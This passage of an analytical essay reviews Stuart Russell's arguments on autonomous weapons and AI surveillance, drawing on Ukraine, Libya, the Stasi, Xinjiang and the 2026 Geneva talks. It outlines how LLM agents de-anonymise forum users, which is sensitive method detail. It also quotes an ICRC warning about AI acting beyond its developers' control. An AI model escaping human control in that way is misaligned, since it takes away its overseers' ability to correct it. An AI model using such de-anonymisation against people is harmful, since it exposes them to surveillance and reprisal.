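| Harop drone hunting a radar by itself | No, if "human targets" is strict | Yes | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No |
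| Drone that loses its link after the pilot has chosen the target | No | Probably not | No, it is "semi-autonomous" |
| Drone that loses its link and then finds its own target | Yes, if the target is a person | Yes | Yes |

The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it hits something. Russell calls it probably the clearest existing example of an autonomous weapon. It has a ten-foot wingspan and a fifty-pound warhead, and it can search a region for up to six hours for anything that meets a criterion, such as a signal resembling that of an anti-aircraft radar. A radar isn't a human target, though, so the Harop doesn't strictly fit the definition he quotes. The example is also less clear than he suggests because the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises a mode in which an operator watches the drone's video and can call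 off the attack. Whether a Harop is an autonomous weapon could therefore depend on the mode used.

The most important test of these definitions is a drone that loses its radio link, because jamming makes this common. If the pilot has already marked a particular truck, the drone is finishing an attack that a person chose, much like a guided missile. The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning it is intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. If the link fails earlier and the drone picks out a truck by itself, all the definitions that cover trucks count it as autonomous. In the hard case between these two, the drone loses sight of the marked truck behind some trees and then locks on to a similar-looking truck that the pilot did not choose.

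### From sensing to strike

The attack runs through several steps, and a person can step in at some of them more easily than at others:

1. Before launch, a person sets the task, which includes the area, the length of time and the target profile.
2. The weapon collects data through cameras, radar receivers or other sensors.
3. Software classifies what the sensors pick up, usually by giving each object a score for how well it matches the profile.
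4. The weapon selects one of the objects whose score is high enough.
5. It attacks, by firing or by flying into the target.

In common military terms, a person who must approve the choice at step 4 is "in the loop", and someone who watches and can veto the attack is "on the loop". If nobody can do either, the last human decision was at step 1, and the outcome depends on how well the person who made it foresaw what the weapon would encounter.

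Foreseeing this is difficult even with good software. Suppose the software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank only 1% of the time. In an area with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it will flag 9 or 10 tanks and about 20 civilian vehicles, so about two thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. On an open battlefield with no civilian traffic, the same software would make hardly any such mistakes. The commander can require a higher confidence score before the weapon attacks, but then it will miss more tanks. So the limits on area and time matter at least as much as the software's accuracy. The ICRC made a similar point when it called autonomous weapons "unpredictable", unlike a bullet with its predictable path, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

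Having a person in the loop isn't always a strong safeguard. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The software had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers who decided to fire had about a minute to do so and little to go on besides that classification.

After launch, any veto also needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Somebody has to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses its link will return, crash, continue to the target already chosen, or look for another. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from looking for another target. By contrast, Russell mentions an American programme, CODE, that aimed to let groups of drones hunt with at best intermittent radio contact (p. 112).

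The expert group's draft does not require a human to approve each attack. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the draft's proposed safeguard is "context appropriate human judgment and control". The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is about as flexible. A commander could satisfy either standard by thinking carefully at step 1 and then releasing the weapon.

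### Libya and Ukraine

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The panel's March 2021 report describes fighting in 2020 between the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down Haftar's troops and supply convoys as they retreated. The panel wrote that these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

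The panel described what the weapon could do and said that the forces used it, but didn't identify a strike that the weapon carried out by itself or anyone killed in one. Many news reports nonetheless took the panel's account to mean that a robot had killed someone without human orders for the first time. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said later in 2021 that the weapon cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. A force in Libya probably used a weapon with some autonomous ability, but nobody has published flight records or video that would show whether it used that ability.

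Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, most of it about drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and even without jamming the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, as the drone descends behind buildings or trees. Engineers have therefore added small onboard computers. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025, drawing largely on Ukrainian sources, that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons under any of the three definitions.

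In 2023 a Ukrainian company, Saker, told *New Scientist* that its drones had, on a small scale, found and attacked targets without human help. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. Both may have had reason to exaggerate, since Saker was selling drones and the agency was describing an enemy's weapon. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried a computer powerful enough to recognise a vehicle, but not whether a person approved a particular attack. For that they would need the drone's settings at launch and the control records, which armies seldom publish.

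Accounts from late 2026 remain cautious on this point. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, states that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, but a campaign briefing is not evidence about any particular strike. It also mentions Gaza and Iran, but in connection with military AI more broadly, which includes software that only recommends targets. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some instances, but not yet widely. The Turkish broadcaster A News notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks.

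The evidence shows heavy use of weapons that complete an attack on their own, while the use of weapons that choose their own targets is plausible but unverified. Converting the first kind into the second may take little more than a software change, which would leave few traces visible to outsiders.

### Scalable weapons of mass destruction

Russell thinks the usual argument against these weapons, that machines should not decide to kill people, fails to persuade governments bent on strategic superiority. In *Human Compatible* (pp. 112–113), he instead argues from three premises that autonomous weapons are "scalable weapons of mass destruction".

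The most basic danger is that an army could kill more people just by buying more weapons. Rifles and remotely piloted drones need people to operate them, so killing more people with them takes more soldiers, but autonomous weapons need no operators. Russell compares this to Google, which answers billions of searches a day with millions of computers rather than millions of employees.

This is right about supervision but leaves out other work. Someone has to transport, charge, arm and launch a million drones, and find out roughly where the victims are. Scalability alone also doesn't make something a weapon of mass destruction in Russell's sense. Landmines need no supervisor, and armies have laid them by the million. They have killed and maimed on a large scale, but they fall short of his definition because each mine stays where it is and kills whoever treads on it.

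Autonomous weapons would leave property intact and could kill only the people who might resist an occupying army, whereas nuclear weapons and carpet bombing destroy cities that an attacker might want to keep. Russell adds that autonomous weapons could wipe out an entire ethnic group, or all the followers of a religion if they have a visible sign of it. He says that a weapon could choose its targets by age, sex, uniform or skin colour.

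Russell's argument is compatible with the complaint that autonomous weapons are unpredictable and can't tell civilians from soldiers, because the two worries concern different users. An army that wants to obey the law needs a weapon that rarely makes mistakes, but an attacker who wants to kill every man of fighting age in a town can tolerate many, and the technology for that is easier to build. His argument would therefore hold even if his more optimistic assumptions about accuracy were wrong.

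His last premise is that autonomous weapons have no clear threshold beyond which their use becomes unthinkable. Any use of a nuclear weapon would cross a line that states have avoided crossing since 1945, sometimes only by luck. Attacks with autonomous weapons could grow gradually from a hundred casualties to a thousand, and then to a hundred thousand, without any one step that clearly changed the nature of the attacks.

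This is true of the weapons' physical effects, but not all thresholds are physical. Chemical weapons can also kill ten people or ten thousand, yet states treat any use of them as crossing a line, largely because of a treaty and a long-standing taboo. Governments could draw a similar line for autonomous weapons, for instance between those that attack objects and those that attack people. Russell's premise is therefore a better reason to make such a rule than to predict that escalation will happen.

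In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effect. Autonomous weapons could meet this definition if they were made and used in huge numbers. Russell doesn't expect them to end the world as in the *Terminator* films. He thinks that "simple-minded killer robots" are not the main source of existential risk, although a superintelligent machine in conflict with humanity could arm itself with them (p. 113).

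### The Slaughterbots exchange

Russell helped present the argument on film before the book appeared. *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017 by the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk), shows a company unveiling palm-sized drones that recognise a face, fly at it and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the component technologies already exist. He writes in *Human Compatible* that he has been told the Swiss defence department built and tested a real one and found it lethal (p. 111), though he cites no document.

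Paul Scharre (2017), a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, replied a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that somebody could build such a drone, but disputed four assumptions the film needs: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks with them. He thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. Defenders can jam drones, shoot them down or stop them with nets, and armies were already spending money on these defences.

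Scharre objected to the scenario but was not defending autonomous weapons in general. In *Army of None* (2018), he worries that they could fail on a large scale before people could intervene, or that opposing systems could escalate a fight too fast for anyone to stop it.

Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all connected with the Future of Life Institute. They mainly argued that a weapon of mass destruction could emerge without anyone setting out to build one. If arms companies mass-produce small antipersonnel drones for ordinary military use, the drones will reach other buyers, as rifles do. The four also argued that a ban would be much easier to enforce before large-scale manufacture than after it, and they were unconvinced that known defences could protect a whole population.

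Events since then have contradicted Scharre on production. Ukraine's government says the country made well over a million small attack drones in 2024, and Russia has also made huge numbers. As Russell's side had said, states did this to fight a war, without any plan for mass murder. The evidence on defences is mixed. Jamming brings down many drones, and both armies hang nets over roads. But jamming doesn't stop a drone that steers itself using its camera, so greater autonomy removes the defence that has worked best. Nets and shotguns still work, but they protect a road or a trench more easily than a city.

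The assumptions about terrorists matter mainly to the film. In the book, Russell's attacker is usually a state or an occupying force, and states have factories and logistics. The war has also shown that some soldiers will hunt civilians with small drones. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. Human pilots carried out those attacks, so requiring a person to choose each target doesn't prevent atrocities. It does limit them, because each attack takes a pilot's time, and Russell expects autonomy to remove that limit.

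### Who answers for the dead

Another argument against autonomous weapons concerns responsibility, and it would apply even if only a few of them existed. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an airborne weapon, guided by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly surrendering. Had a human pilot done this, a court could try the pilot. Sparrow goes through the candidates in the machine's case and rejects each one:

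- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and a system that learns and decides for itself will do things they could not predict.
- The officer who sent the weapon out did not order the killing, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the order determines what it does.
- The machine made the choice, but holding it responsible would require some way of punishing it, and it cannot suffer.

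Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death, so it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes. He compares using such a weapon to sending child soldiers into battle, because children also have enough autonomy to act unpredictably but not enough to be blamed for what they do.

The best reply is that the officer can still be responsible, because people can be responsible for a risk they take even if they can't foresee exactly how things will go wrong. We'd blame someone who released a tiger in a playground, even though they couldn't say which child it would attack. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to engineering projects. Engineers build to an agreed tolerance for failure, and if a bridge falls down we can ask whether the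 tolerance was too high, whether the builder failed to meet it or whether somebody overloaded the bridge. If none of these is true, the deaths are an accident and nobody is to blame, which also happens in wars without robots.

I think this is a good answer for weapons like the Harop, whose target profile a person set and whose limits a person should know. They are very different from the machine Sparrow imagines, which has reasons of its own. The answer is weaker in practice because war-crimes law generally requires intent, or something close to it, and a prosecutor would have to show that a commander knew enough about the software to foresee the attack. A ministry, a manufacturer and an officer may share responsibility in principle without anyone being tried. Rules about testing, records and who must sign for a launch could narrow that gap, so it is as much a reason for regulation as for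 a ban.

### Whether machines could obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued the opposite, based on how human soldiers behave. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating them. Arkin argues that soldiers kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or revenge, and that robots have none of these motives. Because a robot doesn't need to protect its own life, it can hold fire until it is sure, where a frightened soldier might shoot first.

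Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor" to make this work. When the weapon's other software suggests an attack, the governor checks it against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks it if it breaks any of them. Arkin claims that such machines might in time behave better than soldiers, not that they would behave perfectly.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objects that a governor can block an attack on a civilian only if the weapon has first identified the person as a civilian. The law requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and each of these can depend on what people intend. A farmer with a rifle, for example, may be guarding sheep. Image recognition has improved enormously since Arkin wrote, but this helps much more with detecting the rifle than with working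 out why the farmer has it.

Even solving that problem would not address Russell's worry, because an army that wants to kill civilians could leave the governor out or change its constraints. Arkin's argument is strongest for narrow uses by careful armies, such as defending a ship against missiles, where few civilians are present and speed matters.

### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

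Until then, the states had only told the expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). By September 2026 the group had agreed on a set of elements. The conference gave it a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" the instrument and recommend its legal form. According to A News, this could be a binding protocol to the convention, but the conference did not promise one.

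Delegations argued for hours over the choice of verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) nevertheless described the result as the opening of formal negotiations. The states did not go that far, although drafting an instrument is a step beyond listing its elements.

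Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The disagreement was partly about whether new law is needed, since the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying the *Guardian*, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although it is among the countries with the most to gain from autonomous drones.

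UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and, A News reports, said the way to a binding agreement was "still open". Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It also gave a newer reason for urgency, warning that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them (quoted in Spanish by ABC Color). This warning adds misalignment to a debate that had mostly been about misuse and accidents.

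The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended limiting these others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radar stations, which are military in themselves, unlike a school that soldiers have occupied. A Harop hunting radars might be lawful under such a rule, but a drone that hunts people by face or uniform would not. The rule would draw the kind of line that Russell says these weapons lack.

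States that want binding rules could also negotiate them outside the convention, which works by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument, and A News reports that Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible forum. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines is a precedent, negotiated separately by a group of states frustrated with the same convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and several European countries have recently withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

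## Surveillance that no longer needs watchers

Face recognition could let a drone hunt a particular person, but police mostly use it to identify people on camera. Automated surveillance usually gives an official a name, and the official decides what happens next. Machines take over the watching, which once needed so many people that no state could watch everyone closely.

### Five steps from a record to a name

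Automated surveillance works in five steps:

1. Collection. Cameras, phones, banks, shops and checkpoints produce records, often for some other purpose such as sending a bill.
2. Identification. Software works out whom a record concerns. A phone number or a bank card makes this easy. For a face, the software turns the picture into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs, and reports a match if the difference is small enough.
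3. Linking. Software joins the records that concern the same person, so that a number plate, a phone and a bank card become one file.
4. Interpretation. A person or a program works out what someone said or did, and what it means.
5. Flagging. If the result fits a rule or exceeds a score, the system alerts an official.

An error at an early step can carry through to the end. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had nothing to do with, because software had matched his driving-licence photograph to blurry footage from the shop. People reviewed the match before the arrest and did not catch the mistake.

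Data collection is already extensive in countries that have no secret police. Russell lists purchases, internet use, electricity use, calls, health records and the locations of phones and cars among the data that companies collect and sell (p. 104). Governments can buy this data, which was one of Anthropic's concerns in its dispute with the US Department of Defense.

For a long time, interpretation was the step of surveillance that machines did worst. Intelligence agencies have used keyword search for years, but a search for "bomb" returns film reviews along with threats, and a search for "demonstration" misses people who call theirs a picnic. Someone had to read the results, so the number of readers limited how much of its collected data a state could understand.

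### What language models add

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can do much of that reading. It can summarise a year of someone's messages, translate them, and work out from context that the picnic is a protest. An official can also ask it which people seem to be losing patience with the government, which a keyword search could not reveal.

Language models can also identify people who never give their names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew from LinkedIn links in the users' profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, had a model remove names, links and usernames, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the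 rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so the 67% probably overstates how well the method works on people who are. The researchers also tried it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of these names to be correct, but could not be certain because nobody had published the scientists' identities.

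A second method shows how a state might search a large database. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account, and software converted the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The software then picked the 100 accounts closest to each profile. Other models reasoned about these candidates, chose one or none, and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, this method found 45.1% of the people. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and an older technique, once used to identify anonymous Netflix customers, found 0.1%.

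A person's risk of being identified grows with how much they write. In another test, the researchers split the activity of Reddit users into two halves and tried to match the halves using only the films each user had discussed. When 90% of its matches were correct, the method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues stress that their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a lower cost. At $1 to $4 per account, trying to identify 10 million account holders would cost $10 million to $40 million, which many governments could afford. The researchers doubt that AI companies can prevent this, because summarising, searching and ranking all look harmless. They also report that Du and colleagues (2025) built a system of four cooperating agents that inferred sensitive personal details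 from pseudonymous posts with 85–92% accuracy.

There is little public evidence that states already use language models this way. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned an account whose user asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for checking Uyghurs' travel bookings against police records. The request does not show that anyone built such a tool.

### Russell's comparison with the Stasi

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (pp. 103–104) that the Stasi kept files on the great majority of East German households, listened to phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in flats and hotels. It preferred breaking people psychologically to imprisoning or executing them. By his account, its files reached an estimated twenty billion pages, and information began to arrive faster than any human organisation could process it. If a regime adopts AI for control, he expects the effect to be like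 having a personal Stasi operative watch each citizen around the clock.

No state has enough people to watch everyone all the time. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person continuously takes more than four officers working 40 hours each. Watching all 16 million East Germans this way would have taken nearly 70 million officers.

Russell's figure of twenty billion pages for the Stasi's files looks much too high, though, even allowing for what the Stasi destroyed. The surviving files fill about 111 kilometres of shelves, which at around 10,000 sheets per metre makes roughly a billion sheets.

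Historians who have worked through the files give far lower figures than the more important claim, that "by some estimates" more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a study by Helmut Müller-Enbergs that counted about 189,000 informants in 1989, or roughly one East German in 100, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, questioned the 189,000 figure in 2013, and it may count some people twice.

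The 189,000 informers were a little under 2% of East Germany's roughly 10 or 11 million people of working age. Adding the Stasi's full-time staff of about 91,000 brings the total to under 3%. By Müller-Enbergs's count, 620,000 people, including some West Germans, informed at some point in the state's history, equal to only about 6% of the working-age population.

Russell's figure may come from John Koehler's 1999 history of the Stasi, which estimated one informer for every 6.5 citizens. That would be about 2.5 million people, close to a quarter of working-age adults. But the estimate includes people who only occasionally passed on information, not just registered informers who reported to a Stasi officer.

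The lower figure changes Russell's argument in two ways. If the Stasi could frighten a country with under 3% of its workers, a shortage of watchers did not prevent repression, and a state today could copy the Stasi without AI. But 189,000 informers could not have heard most of what 16 million people said to one another, so software that reads every message would exceed the Stasi's surveillance by more than Russell's figure implies.

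Replacing informers with software also removes the risk that an informer's conscience will lead them to confess. The Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a collection of essays on the Stasi, reports that many informers got out in the 1980s by confessing to a friend or a pastor. The Stasi dropped them because they were no longer useful as spies.

### A hundred targets among ten million people

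Suppose 100 people in a country of 10 million are planning an attack, and the state uses software to judge every citizen. Even if the software is right 99% of the time, both about plotters and about everyone else, most of the people it flags will be innocent, just as the weapon that looks for ten tanks among 2,000 civilian vehicles will mostly flag civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
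|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is the number of flagged plotters divided by everyone flagged:

99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000.

The software flags nearly all the plotters, but it also flags 100,000 innocent people. If an officer needs ten hours to check each name, the checks would take a million hours, or more than 500 officers working for a year. For even half of the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, a thousandth of its current rate.

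Testing the flagged people again helps if the second test makes different mistakes. A second test that is also 99% accurate would leave about 98 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, and a third would leave 97 plotters and 10 innocent people. But different tests tend to make the same mistakes. A historian of terrorism who reads extremist websites for work will look suspicious in any test that examines browsing.

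Software that can decline to answer may do better than a test that must judge everyone. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one in 10,000 of the accounts their method examined had a match to find, it would still identify at least 9% of the people who had a match, and 90% of its answers would be right.

That estimate rests on too few cases to be conclusive. To be right 90% of the time when matches are so rare, the method can wrongly name a match for at most about one in a million accounts that have none, but the experiment included only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of its answers would be right. The researchers say the measure varies a lot when matches are rare. Identifying an author is also easier to check than predicting a crime, because an investigator can look for further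 details that fit the person.

Wrong flags harm a state that wants accuracy, because they lead to wasted work, lawsuits or lost votes. They do much less harm to a state that wants to frighten people, and may even help it. When the police question an innocent person, that person will tell others, who learn that harmless behaviour can attract the police.

Surveillance can frighten people out of joining a plot even if most of the people it flags are innocent, as long as the guilty are much more likely to be flagged than others. In the example, joining the plot raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%. Everyone else still has a 1% chance, which gives them a good reason to avoid anything that looks suspicious.

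In June 1989 the Stasi counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*. A 99% accurate test of East Germany's 16 million people would have found 2,475 of those members and wrongly flagged about 160,000 other people. Although so many errors would have made the test a poor way to find the opposition, it would still have been effective at discouraging people from joining.

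### Xinjiang's policing platform

The best-documented case of a state acting on automated flags is in Xinjiang, in north-western China. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system used in a campaign against the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims, mostly Uyghurs. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform. Between January 2018 and February 2019 it reverse-engineered the app to find out what it was built to do, with help from a Berlin security company.

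The platform follows the five steps closely. It draws on face-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones and computers over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek. It combines the data and flags people it rates as potential threats, and officials send some of them to political education camps. The app's code listed 36 types of people for officials to look into. Its grounds for suspicion, nearly all of them legal behaviour, included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, rarely talking to neighbours and collecting money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

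Human Rights Watch saw the app but not the computers behind it, so it could not measure how often the flags were wrong. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published documents that the Chinese government called fabrications. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to "education and training", meaning the camps, and arrested another 706. That proportion suggests officials did little to check whether each flag was right.

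But surveillance in Xinjiang still relied on human watchers. The region hired large numbers of police, and officials visited homes and filled in forms on the app. The software kept the records and flagged people, whom officials then investigated.

### Unrest and purchases of face recognition

Economists have tried to measure whether such technology works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines two Chinese datasets. One contains 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, which software extracted from news reports. The other contains 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 public-security contracts with companies that make face-recognition software.

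Police bought more of this software, and more high-resolution cameras, after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district that usually contains a city and the surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much figures vary, software purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

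Police buy face recognition software where they expect trouble, so comparing prefectures that had more of it with those that had less would not show whether it then reduced unrest. The researchers instead used the weather, which police cannot control. Some weather makes protest more likely on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more face recognition.

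A stock of face recognition one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and buying it together with cameras cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which fits the idea that footage is of little use until someone or something interprets it. AI that hospitals, schools and state banks had bought made no difference either, so the result probably isn't just due to some places being better run or more prosperous.

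The evidence is good but not conclusive. The estimate of a quarter is only just statistically significant, and the data cannot show whether police identified protesters or people stayed home because they feared the cameras. The study also covers a period before powerful language models, and Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of new recruits went into desk jobs instead of onto patrol. This is direct evidence that the technology replaces some watchers, but it also shows that police still wanted people to work with the software's output.

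Repression also helped the industry grow. Companies that won a police contract after unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, a rise of 48.6%, including products for ordinary businesses. They became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These purchases coincide with a wider decline in the countries' institutions, but the technology may not be the cause, because a government that is already becoming more repressive would also buy more surveillance.

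### Falling silent

People may change their behaviour just because they think someone is watching, even if no one punishes them. According to the Bundesarchiv book, the Stasi's informers poisoned the atmosphere, and many people fell silent for fear of eavesdroppers. That is a historian's judgement, but economists have since measured some of the damage.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's district borders, where the density of informers differed. After reunification, counties with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions, lower incomes and more unemployment. Those effects came from human informers, whom people might discover among their own friends. Surveillance by software might do less harm to trust between neighbours but make people more careful about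 everything they write.

Jonathon Penney (2016) studied self-censorship more directly in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Views fell suddenly by a fifth or more after the revelations, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

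The study measures what people did, which is better evidence than asking them whether they feel watched. But it rests on a single event, and public interest in terrorism also rises and falls for other reasons. If surveillance did cause the drop, readers in a democracy gave up something legal although no one had threatened them for it. The effect would presumably be much stronger in a country that sends people to camps for using too much electricity.

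### Scoring behaviour with rewards and punishments

Russell gives three objections to a government scheme that scores citizens' behaviour and rewards or punishes them for it (pp. 106–107).

His first is the psychological harm of living under constant monitoring and coercion, which could leave people miserable while society appears harmonious. Rewards would also spoil the good deeds they are meant to encourage. He says that if visiting a sick friend in hospital earns points, the visit has no more moral significance than stopping at a red light, and the friend will know it.

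A study of Israeli day-care centres provides some evidence, in a much smaller setting, for Russell's worry that people can forget how to do something voluntarily. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some centres start fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service instead of imposing on the staff, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

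His second objection, that citizens would learn to raise their official scores, is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working once people have a reason to raise it. In a note (p. 309), he describes an American college ranking that used professors' salaries as a sign of their quality. Universities responded by raising salaries, which did nothing for students. Citizens who earn points for patriotism would likewise learn to display it, and the government would know less about what they really thought.

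The third objection is that a single standard of virtue does not allow for the many kinds of people who can contribute to a successful society in different ways. The second objection is the most likely to worry an autocrat, because if it is right, the scheme would fail even at its own aim. A ruler who only wants outward obedience could accept the misery and the uniformity.

### What China's social credit system does

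Researchers have found that China's social credit system is a collection of separate databases, blacklists and local experiments that followed a government plan published in 2014. It has no national score for individuals, although Western readers often take it to be exactly the scheme that Russell describes, with one score for every citizen. Much of the system deals with companies, for instance whether they pay taxes and meet safety rules. Sesame Credit, which does give people a number, is a commercial scheme from the company behind the payment app Alipay.

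The part with the greatest effect on individuals is a court blacklist of people who have not obeyed a judgment, typically by failing to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. According to official figures, the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets by the end of 2018. The punishment is harsh, but it follows a court ruling and depends more on a list and an identity number than on AI.

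Some local experiments come closer to Russell's description. The city of Rongcheng started residents with 1,000 points, took points away for offences such as traffic violations, and added them for things like charitable work. High scorers got small benefits such as discounts. The system still relied on people to watch residents, and officials entered much of the information by hand. The EU's ban on social scoring would probably cover some schemes of this kind.

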